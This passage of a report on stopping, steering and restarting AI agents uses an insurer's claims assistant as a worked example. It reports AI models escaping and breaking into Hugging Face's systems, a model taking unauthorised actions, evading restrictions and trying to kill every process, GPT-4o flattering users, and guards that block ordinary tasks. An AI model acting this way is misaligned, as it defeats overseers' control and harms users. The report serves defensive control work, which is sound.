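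| Hold irreversible actions | Actions that the insurer can undo | Claims that are waiting for a held action | Reviewers with authority to release or cancel it |
| Earlier model or simpler rules | Ordinary claims, perhaps with worse results | Claims that the new version began and the old one can't interpret | Engineers who can restore the old version, and staff for claims it can't handle |
| Hand over to people | All work, at the speed of the staff | Claims whose history staff can't reconstruct | Trained staff with their own access |
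| Stop entirely | Only what people and other systems do | Whatever was under way | Staff who can find and repair unfinished work |

Refusing new tasks suits a planned upgrade, but it does little to stop duplicate payments, because the faulty assistant keeps processing the claims it already has.

A read-only state must also block tools that send text outside the company, since a web search can disclose a customer's diagnosis. Removing tools doesn't always make an agent complete fewer tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports results for a defence in which a model chose the relevant tools before the agent started. Attacks succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time, and the agent completed 69.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1 per cent when it had every tool. These results may not apply to a read-only state,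 because the filter tried to keep whatever each task needed, while a read-only state removes tools that most claims need. The agent also used a model from 2024.

Holding irreversible actions can block more work than the insurer expects, because later steps may depend on the held one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that checks agents' tool calls against rules. In the medical tests, it blocked agents from registering patients, and they completed only 0.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. With the guard, the success rate of attacks that needed no tool call fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 per cent. Similarly, the claims assistant can still give customers wrong advice if it can chat with them while its payments are on hold.

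Returning to an earlier model helps only if the new model caused the problem. If the cause is a faulty invoice feed, the old model will read the same invoices. The old version must also work with the current tools and data. Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new code from servers that were working correctly.

People can take over only if there are enough of them. Suppose the assistant handles 400 claims a day, and ten staff can each handle 15. If they take over, they process 150 a day and the backlog grows by 250. If only 40 of the daily claims are urgent, the staff can keep up with those, provided someone sorts the claims first. The staff also need to know what the assistant has done so far. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design that sends a person the full history of the task when an agent keeps proposing a call that breaks a rule. The software also blocks that call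 permanently. The handover must also stop the agent from acting on the same case. Angie Jones, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), suggests that a person's reply to a customer should cancel any reply the agent has pending.

Stopping a system entirely takes more than ending a process. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company CrowdStrike sells a tool that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Cutting the electricity is more drastic but not necessarily quicker or more certain. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. It concludes that US authorities couldn't lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough.

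The insurer can choose a different state for each kind of action. It could hold ordinary payments, hand emergency hotel bookings to staff and let the assistant keep drafting assessments. This works only if the enforcement point can distinguish these actions, so the insurer has to build in that ability before it needs to halt anything.

### Leaving the work consistent

A halt can arrive between two steps that belong together. Within one database, a transaction prevents this by making a group of changes all take effect or all fail. But an insurer can't put its bank, a supplier and an email in one transaction. Long transactions can also lock records and keep other users waiting.

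Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way round long transactions in *Sagas* (1987). They divide the work into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which is a short transaction. For each step that may need undoing, a developer writes a compensating step, C. The software then guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either every step happens, or the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Compensating for a step doesn't erase it, just as a customer's returning a duplicate payment doesn't erase the fact that it was made.

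Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the software saves checkpoints, restarts from the latest one and completes the missing steps. Jones gives the example of an agent filling in a web form when the page changes. If the agent starts over, it may submit something twice, and if it guesses where to continue, it may skip a required field. She recommends recording each confirmed step and attaching an idempotency key to any action that must happen only once.

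After a fault, the latest checkpoint may be wrong. If the assistant began misreading invoices at 2 p.m. and an alert came at 2:05, a checkpoint from 2:03 may contain a misread amount. Staff should restore a checkpoint from before 2 p.m. and compare it with bank and supplier records, because payments made after it was saved won't appear in it.

### An order halted at the third step

Suppose a flood ruins a customer's washing machine, and the claims assistant orders a €620 replacement. A stop order takes effect at 2:14 p.m., just after the assistant asks to book a fitter.

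| Step | Compensating step | Log at 2:14 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the machine | Release the reservation | Confirmed |
| 2. Pay the supplier €620 | Request a refund | Confirmed |
| 3. Book a fitter for Thursday | Cancel the booking (€40 fee) | Sent, no reply |
| 4. Email the customer the date | Send a correction | Not started |
| 5. Close the claim | Reopen the claim | Not started |

If staff do nothing more, a fitter may arrive on Thursday to find nobody at home. The claim also still looks open, so another staff member could order a second machine.

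Staff need to find out whether the third step happened. The safest way is to check the fitter's booking system, because that changes nothing. If the system doesn't allow look-ups and the insurer still wants the booking, staff can repeat the request with the same idempotency key, which prevents a second booking.

They then have to decide whether to finish the sequence or undo it. If the order is correct and the halt concerned something else, they should confirm the booking, email the customer and close the claim. If the assistant ordered the wrong machine, they should cancel the fitter, request the refund and release the reservation. Undoing it costs €40 and depends on the supplier agreeing to the refund. The assistant hadn't emailed the customer, so nobody has to send a correction. This is a good reason to put messages to customers near the end of a sequence.

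The assistant can't do this clean-up, because staff have revoked its credentials and may not trust its judgement. A person or a separate recovery program needs its own access. The stop order must also leave the recovery routes open. If it blocks all traffic with the payment service, for example, it may also block the refund request.

The insurer could instead let the assistant finish an order before it stops. If two steps remain and each takes 20 seconds, stopping takes 40 seconds longer. This is reasonable if the order is sound, but if the order itself is the fault, letting the assistant finish it is dangerous.

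### Switching while the fallback can still cope

The system also has to switch to its fallback state early enough for the fallback to work. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design for this called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers trust. The complex controller runs only while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws based on those of the older 747. Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

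How early the system must switch to its fallback depends on what the fallback can do. For example, suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and its fallback is to brake. If the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. A half-second delay before braking adds another metre, so the fallback must take over at least 3 metres from an obstacle. If worn brakes are half as strong, the distance rises to 5 metres. A monitor that switches at 3 metres would then be too late, even though it works as before.

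The claims assistant has a similar limit. In the earlier example, it began adding six duplicate payments a minute to a 6 p.m. batch at 2 p.m. Suppose the insurer can't delay the batch because it also contains everyone else's payments. The fallback is for two clerks to remove the duplicates by hand. Each duplicate takes a clerk three minutes, so together they remove one every 1.5 minutes.

If the assistant stops making payments m minutes after 2 p.m., the batch contains 6m duplicates, and removing them takes 9m minutes. The clerks have 240 − m minutes until the batch leaves. They can finish only if

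9m ≤ 240 − m, so m ≤ 24

The assistant therefore has to stop by 2:24 p.m. for the clerks to remove all its duplicate payments before the 6 p.m. deadline. In the 38-minute halt, the last of its 216 duplicates went into the batch at about 2:36. The clerks would have had 204 minutes, enough to remove 136 of them, and the other 80, worth €147,200, would have gone out. With four clerks, the assistant can stop as late as about 2:43, so the 38-minute halt would be soon enough.

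These calculations are possible because the robot's speed and the batch size are easy to measure. Often nobody can calculate how close an agent is to an unrecoverable mistake, and some actions, such as emailing a medical report, cannot be undone. Simplex also depends on a trustworthy fallback. A team that hasn't processed a claim by hand for two years may be slower than planned, so the insurer should time the clerks before relying on the 1.5-minute figure.

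### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A fallback can also do harm if the system misjudges the situation. This happened in San Francisco with a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructed the taxi's collision from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by engineers.

At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in another car struck a pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody on board. The car began braking just before it hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

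About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. The pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Remote staff had connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

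The car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected an unexplained problem with the car's movement, though it never recognised that a person was trapped.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) shows that after a collision, the software would pull the car out of traffic in many cases and keep it where it was in others, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Either fallback could be right. A stationary car may block an ambulance, and Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have influenced the design. But to choose between the two, the software had to correctly diagnose a confusing crash within a fraction of a second.

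The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this collision. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it holds up traffic. That seems right, because a car that waits ten seconds can still pull over afterwards. He also advises readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, and parts of the engineering report are heavily redacted.

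Handing over to people didn't work well either. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, saw and heard the collision, but Cruise's crisis team had no clear account of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours later.

The insurer could make the same kind of mistake with an automatic clean-up. If the software reclaimed money as soon as it received an alert about duplicate payments, a false alert would lead it to take money from customers with valid claims. Holding new payments is a better first step because staff can release them later. The insurer should reclaim money only after someone has confirmed which payments were duplicates.

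### Stopping the agent or steering it

People disagree about how often an organisation should use the most severe fallback. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues for being able to shut everything down. It cites the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

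Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that broader interventions cause more collateral damage. Disconnecting a data centre, for example, causes much more than disconnecting one chip. They suggest looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. But they say a broader, more disruptive measure may be justified if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

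Sometimes a narrow restriction isn't possible. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein.

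The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. According to the Finnish trade outlet ETN, the company says most trouble comes from agents that pursue a legitimate task too single-mindedly, for example by deleting files that are in the way. Stopping such an agent also stops useful work, and users may try to bypass controls that interrupt them too often. Check Point would instead block the unsafe action and offer the agent a safe alternative, an approach it calls steering.

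In Check Point's own experiment, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed almost as many tasks as with no protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiment took place in a research setting, so the result doesn't show how a commercial product would perform. Check Point also has an interest in the result because, according to Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026), it sells a detector for tool calls that don't fit the user's request.

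Academic results give steering some support. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested software that checks an action before it takes effect and gives the agent corrective feedback. Across four sets of tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent, while task success rose by up to 12.7 per cent. According to the paper, such tests rarely inspect what happens inside the tools.

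Other experiments show that feedback often isn't enough to keep the work going. With *LEANGUARD*'s strict rules, success on ordinary tasks outside medicine fell from 60.2 to 24.3 per cent. Across all the tests, agents completed 1,918 ordinary cases without the guard but failed them with the guard and its feedback. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that a programming agent left harmless work unfinished in 55 of 300 guarded runs, and identifies continuing safely after an intervention as the main remaining problem.

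Steering can also harm an agent that is doing nothing wrong. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) replayed recorded runs up to a given step, inserted a message and let the agent finish. Every steering method lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded. The messages were meant to improve performance rather than safety, but a false security alert would interrupt a correctly working agent in much the same way.

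The main objection to steering is that it leaves the cause of the problem in place. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* (2026) lists cutting off tools, suspending the session and isolating the agent as options short of taking it offline. Straiker, which sells such controls, argues elsewhere that blocking a dangerous tool call leaves the agent vulnerable. If an attacker's instructions are in the claims assistant's memory, refusing one payment won't remove them, and the next attempt may take a route that no rule covers. Check Point accepts this objection for hijacked agents and says software should stop them immediately, without waiting for a person.

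The Cruise case supports the objection too. After the collision, Cruise decided not to suspend its fleet, so other cars with the same collision software stayed on the road. Those cars stopped in California only after the state suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere two days later.

For the claims assistant, the choice should depend on whether staff know the cause and whether the remaining controls cover it. If the assistant pays invoices twice because of a known fault in the payment record, staff need only hold its payments and can let it keep drafting assessments. If it starts sending customers' files to an unfamiliar address and nobody knows why, staff should stop it entirely. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. If staff can't tell which of the twelve instances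 is responsible, they should stop all twelve.

Between those cases, the insurer can limit how many times it steers the agent before ending the task. The guard tested in *OSGuard* (2026) gives feedback each time it blocks an action, and ends the task if the agent doesn't propose an acceptable action within a fixed number of attempts. The insurer might allow three attempts for the wording of a letter but none for a payment to an account that isn't on the claim.

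## Ordering the stop, carrying it out and restarting

A fallback state only helps once a person or program orders the system into it. In the worked example, the reviewer's decision took 30 of the 38 minutes, and confusion over whether to stop also delayed the end of OpenAI's training run in September 2026. An organisation can shorten this delay without buying anything by deciding in advance how strong the evidence for a stop must be and who may act on it.

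### How sure to be before halting

An alert may be false, so the person who responds can make two mistakes: halting a system that works properly, or letting a faulty one continue. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, C the cost of a false halt, and H the harm that a justified halt avoids, after subtracting what the halt itself costs. Halting loses C when the alert is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Continuing loses H when the alert is true, so its expected loss is pH. Halting is the better choice when

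pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the rule is to halt when

p > C / (C + H)

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

In the worked example, the alert about duplicate payments arrives at 2:05 p.m. Holding payments at once, instead of waiting until 2:35 for the reviewer's decision, prevents 180 duplicates worth €331,200. Suppose customers would return 90 per cent of that money, so the insurer would lose €33,120. A half-hour hold delays some valid payments and leads to a few phone calls, costing perhaps €300. H is then 33,120 − 300 = €32,820, and the threshold is 300 / 33,120, or about 0.9 per cent, so the insurer should hold payments even if 99 out of 100 such alerts are false.

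If stopping all twelve instances for a day costs €20,000 in overtime and late claims, the threshold for the same alert rises to about 60 per cent. But if the alert concerns medical files going to a stranger, and continuing would cost €2 million, the threshold for the same outage is 1 per cent. All these costs are invented.

| Halt | C | H | Halt if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments for 30 minutes | €300 | €32,820 | 0.9% |
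| Stop everything for a day over duplicate payments | €20,000 | €13,120 | 60% |
| Stop everything for a day over leaked medical files | €20,000 | €1,980,000 | 1% |

The formula compares a halt with doing nothing, so the second row still overstates the value of a full stop. If a hold on payments already prevents the duplicates, stopping everything costs another €20,000 and saves nothing more. An organisation that can only shut down its whole system has a high C for every alert and will hesitate each time. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to throttle or suspend their models as well as shut them down, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Staff would probably use the cheaper options, throttling and suspension, most often.

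The insurer can estimate p from its past alerts. If 3 of the last 200 alerts about duplicate payments were true, the estimate is 1.5 per cent. Holding payments after every alert would have cost 197 × €300 = €59,100 in false halts and saved 3 × €32,820 = €98,460. But with only three true alerts, the actual rate could easily be 0.5 per cent, and the automatic hold would then lose money. H is also a guess, especially when the harm is a leaked diagnosis rather than a sum of money. The formula is therefore most useful when C and H are so far apart that a large error in either wouldn't change the decision.

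A halt should be automatic when alerts of that kind usually exceed the threshold and a person would respond too late. The automatic action must also be safe when the alert is wrong or incomplete, which Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was not. For the claims assistant, software can hold payments automatically, and a person can then decide whether to stop everything. After 20 minutes, that person will usually have better evidence than the software had at the start, so p will be much closer to 0 or 1.

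### Who may give the order

Someone with the authority to stop an agent has to be on duty whenever the agent is running. The insurer could let any claims handler hold payments and let the duty manager stop the assistant entirely, with a named deputy covering the manager's dinner break. The insurer shouldn't reprimand a handler who holds payments over a false alert. The €300 is an expected cost of the rule, and a handler who fears blame will wait for more certainty than the formula requires.

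In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted a default rule for pausing its own research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity."

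In most organisations, the person who wants to interrupt expensive work has to make the case for it, and colleagues who disagree can keep the work going by continuing to argue. Under OpenAI's rule, continued disagreement leads to a pause, so those who want to continue have to persuade the others. People still have to carry out the pause, however. A timer that paused the job after 30 minutes unless someone had recorded a reason to continue would work even if all three teams thought another team was handling it.

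It is less clear why the activity should continue during those 30 minutes. If a small doubt justifies a pause at minute 30, the larger doubt at minute 1 should too, unless most alerts are false and staff can clear them quickly. Suppose pausing a job for half an hour costs $5,000 in idle computers, and a breach that the pause would prevent costs $10 million. An immediate pause would be worthwhile if more than 1 alert in 2,000 were true. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often its newer stopping system has ended jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

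Decisions about releasing a model can go to a slower body. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person OpenAI safety panel, led by Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, that can halt the release of a new system. Kolter said the panel can request a delay until the company has taken certain precautions, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. A panel like this can take a week over a model that nobody is using yet, but the insurer needs the duty manager to decide whether to stop a payment that leaves at 6 p.m.

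### OpenAI's Control Room

Once someone has ordered a halt, the order has to reach every copy of the system. OpenAI announced its method for research jobs, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. It works at the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model on the company's chips and produces the output. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
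2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with that identifier to an inference engine.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may still run.
4. If the answer is yes, the engine produces the output and returns it to the job.
5. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the answer is no and the engine refuses the request.

In this report's terms, Control Room is the policy decision point and the engine is the enforcement point. They control whether the model can produce any output, whereas the policy engines described earlier check each tool call after the model has written it.

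Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough to run. The identifier links the job to that approval and makes the stop order easier to apply. Diario TI explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and that one engine may serve several jobs. By stopping an identifier, OpenAI can cut off one job everywhere without interrupting the others that share its engines.

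OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the inference engines rather than in each job's code, which many different researchers write and often change. Nearly all of them use the same few engines to reach a model, and a check there works even if the experiment's own code is broken. Someone could still start an engine without the check, by accident or on purpose, so OpenAI continuously searches its systems for such engines.

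Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job because the software caches authorisations and reuses them for a short time to cope with the number of requests. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds could make four more calls in that time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, which would mean either checking every request with Control Room or sending each stop order to the engines immediately.

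Control Room fails closed. If the service breaks down or an intruder disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. An intruder could therefore interrupt OpenAI's research, but couldn't use the outage to keep a stopped model running. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered all research jobs that used the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

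### What the 35 seconds leave out

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time to notice the problem or decide what to do. They end when the job can no longer get output from a model, though the job's own code may still be running. If the model has already written and started a program that copies files, that program can finish copying them without more output. Control Room also doesn't reverse anything the job has already done.

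It also covers only research. Products such as ChatGPT run on a separate system. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), that system is more centralised and already allows OpenAI to take a model down when necessary. OpenAI hasn't said how long that takes. All the figures for Control Room come from the company, and nobody independent has published a test of them.

The stopping-time condition shows how much the other phases matter. In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. The table combines that target with the 30 minutes allowed for a decision and the maximum delay in Control Room. In the second column, the monitor sends the stop order itself when the alert is issued, which OpenAI says its system can do in sufficiently serious cases.

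| Phase | People decide | The monitor orders the stop |
|---|---|---|
| From suspicious activity surfacing to an alert | 30 min | 30 min |
| Decision | 30 min | None |
| Propagation through Control Room | 35 s | 35 s |
| Total | 60 min 35 s | 30 min 35 s |

Both totals are slightly too low, because they exclude any unwanted behaviour before the monitoring system detected it and any actions still under way at the end. Even so, both would be too long to stop the claims assistant's letters, which sit in a mail queue for ten minutes, but short enough to stop a payment that joined the 6 p.m. batch at 2 p.m. Eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the first total by about 1 per cent, and halving the decision time by about 25 per cent.

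OpenAI's monitoring can be much faster than its target. In the September run, the alert came within 15 minutes of the start of the behaviour. If staff had applied the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the run within about 45 minutes, instead of ending it after roughly two and three-quarter hours. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and that it didn't.

Faster detection takes more computing power. OpenAI checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a monitored model produces, using small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference being monitored, though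 this varies widely between jobs. The insurer could probably detect duplicate payments with far less computing power by comparing each payment with the ledger.

### The order of a full stop

Blocking the model's output is only the first step in stopping an agent completely. A sensible sequence starts with the quickest and narrowest measures and leaves the slow or disruptive ones until later:

1. Block the model's output. This prevents new tool calls and affects nothing except the agent.
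2. Deny the agent's calls at the policy enforcement point, and pause its queues. Calls that the model made before the block may still be on their way, and a script that the agent started can keep making calls without the model.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, beginning with its ability to renew them. This stops requests that bypass the enforcement point, but can take minutes to work everywhere.
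4. Cut the agent's network access. This stops anything that relies on a credential nobody knew about. It comes after revocation because some revocation methods use the same network, and because staff may need that network to cancel an order or request a refund.
5. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, the agent's stored memory and the state of its running programs before anyone repairs or restarts them.

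Staff copy evidence last because it can take an hour, and a duplicate payment goes out every ten seconds until the earlier steps take effect. But they have to plan for the copying from the beginning. Ending a program erases its working memory, so it's better to isolate the program and freeze it. Staff should also switch off any automatic deletion of logs as soon as they order the halt.

The order of the steps matters when people carry them out by hand. Suppose the insurer's network team needs five minutes to isolate a machine, while any duty manager can block the model's output within 35 seconds. If the manager calls the network team first and waits, each faulty instance makes 30 more payments. Blocking the output first reduces that to about four. Ideally, a single command would start the first three steps together, and the manager would need the list only if one of them failed.

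Staff should depart from this order when the next action could be irreversible. If the assistant is sending medical files to an unfamiliar address, they should first close the network route to that address, even if this interrupts other work, because sending another file is worse than delaying a refund.

Commercial products cover different parts of the sequence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have developed kill switches since the incidents of mid-2026. CrowdStrike's tool acts on the agent's program and its network connection, so it stops the software that Control Room leaves running. Microsoft's Entra and Okta's switch act on credentials, with the delays described earlier. A buyer needs to know which of the five steps a product performs, how long each takes, and who will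 carry out the others.

### Withdrawing a whole model

Sometimes the fault is in the model itself, so stopping one job or one agent isn't enough. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update that finished rolling out on Friday 25 April made the model flatter users excessively and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

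No policy check on tool calls would have caught this, because the harm was in the conversation. The prompt change was only an instruction to the model, with the weaknesses described earlier, but it was the fastest measure available and OpenAI could apply it while preparing the full rollback. The rollback was slow partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults in a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could roll back only because it still had the previous version and could run it, but nothing could withdraw the advice people had already received.

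Detection was slow because the tests before release had measured the wrong things. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The threshold formula suggests that even a vague concern from a few experts should have been enough for a short delay, since holding back a change to a chatbot's personality for a week does very little harm.

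A US Commerce Department order about foreign nationals led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An outside authority made the decision, so Anthropic's own thresholds and approval procedures didn't apply. The scope of the halt depended on what Anthropic's software could distinguish. A company that can separate its users by country, customer or type of use can obey a narrow order without cutting off users the order doesn't cover.

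Suspending a model also halts the deployments of customers who didn't order a stop. If the insurer's claims assistant ran on a suspended model, its requests would start to fail at whatever point each claim had reached. Staff would then need the record of confirmed steps to finish or undo any half-completed order. The insurer would also need a second model already tested with its own tools and rules, since a different model may fill in the same payment form differently.

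### Two restarts at OpenAI

An organisation that stops an agent usually wants to restart it. OpenAI has described two restarts in some detail, and they show how much work can be needed before normal service resumes.

The earlier case involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and some staff had limited access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused this access because the model took unauthorised actions that existing tests hadn't revealed.

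OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of single actions. If the monitor finds a problem, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

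Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had observed no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted or how many situations it replayed.

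One of the missed actions is hard to classify. Many of the model's commands had become stuck, so it tried to end every process it had permission to end in its computing environment. The command timed out and did nothing. A test before a restart should rate such an action by what it would have done if it had worked, because the next attempt may not time out. "Low severity" may still be right if nothing important was running there.

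A replay can also miss an unfixed fault by chance. OpenAI acknowledges that the model won't necessarily repeat an unwanted action, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose a fault appears in 20 per cent of replays of a situation. Even if nobody had fixed it, the chance of ten clean replays in a row would be 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. It takes 14 clean replays to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Running the old version in the same replays would show how often the fault appears without the fix.

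The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account. But he doubts that monitoring can be a medium- or long-term solution if the model still tends to evade restrictions, because it will get better at evading them. If developers repeatedly patch the latest symptom, he argues, they are "sitting on a time bomb." OpenAI did change the model's training as well as its monitoring, but the replay tested the safeguards around the model, so it can't show how much the model's own tendencies had changed. His argument implies that before a restart, someone should also be able to explain why a fault has disappeared from the tests.

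The second restart followed the Hugging Face incident and involved many research jobs at once. OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then reviewed each job separately to decide whether it could resume. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

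OpenAI set the strictest conditions for jobs that involved Astra, its most capable upcoming model, or models specialised in cybersecurity, including stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service wouldn't by itself give access to the internet. On 18 August a significant number of jobs had not yet met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

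Examining jobs individually is slow, and OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delays. Restarting everything after fixing the one known fault would be quicker, but a fault that many jobs share would come back in all of them, and staff would find it hard to tell which job had caused any new problem.

Despite this careful restart, OpenAI again suspended training of its most powerful models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Disconnection is simpler than a filtered connection and much easier to verify before a restart, but it prevents the models from practising tasks that need the live internet.

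### Checks before access returns

For the claims assistant, these cases suggest several conditions that the insurer should meet before it restores access.

Staff should know what caused the fault or, if they don't, have a control that would prevent the harm whatever the cause. For example, a rule in the payment service that refuses any payment above the invoiced amount would stop duplicates whether they came from a misread invoice, a faulty record or an attacker's instructions.

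They should then replay the original fault with the repair in place and test related cases that nobody has seen yet, because the repair may work only for the case that prompted it. If the assistant paid the same invoice twice, the tests should also include two invoices with the same number and one invoice split into two payments.

Restarting the assistant should not bring back anything harmful from before the halt. Staff need to review paused payments individually, because reopening the queue would release every duplicate in it. They should restore the assistant's memory to its state before the fault and issue new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones, which someone may have copied.

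If the halt took longer than the deadline, the insurer needs to repair the stop mechanism as well as the assistant. In either case, it should test the mechanism by running a harmless job, ordering a halt and timing how long the job takes to stop.

Somebody who doesn't depend on the assistant's output should approve the restart. A claims manager with a growing backlog has a strong reason to accept weak evidence that restarting is safe. It makes sense to let one person stop the assistant but require two to restart it, because an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than a premature restart.

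The threshold formula also applies to restarting. Suppose each day without the assistant costs €20,000. If the fault remains and all twelve instances restart, a halt that took 38 minutes would again let through 2,592 duplicates worth about €4.77 million, and the insurer would lose a tenth of that, about €477,000. Restarting is worthwhile only if the chance that the fault remains is below 20,000 / 477,000, or about 4 per cent.

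Restarting a single instance divides both the benefit and the possible loss by twelve, so the threshold stays at 4 per cent. But a mistake would cost about €40,000 instead of €477,000, and staff would still learn whether the fault remains. It is usually better to lower the possible loss further with tight limits and remove them gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows a similar progression for new models, from isolated research environments to closely monitored internal use and then to release. The insurer's version might look like this:

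| Stage | What the assistant may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process copies of old claims, with no access to live systems | No duplicates in 300 claims |
| 2 | Propose payments on new claims, with a person releasing each one | No duplicates in 300 proposals |
| 3 | Pay up to €500 without approval, with a total limit of €5,000 a day | Two weeks without a duplicate |
| 4 | Pay up to the normal limits | – |

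After 300 clean claims, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the assistant makes duplicates in fewer than about 1 per cent of similar claims. At 400 claims a day, a 1 per cent rate would still mean four duplicates daily. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 clean claims, or more than a week of normal work. The insurer can start sooner if the payment service independently refuses duplicates, because a duplicate from the assistant would then not cause a loss.

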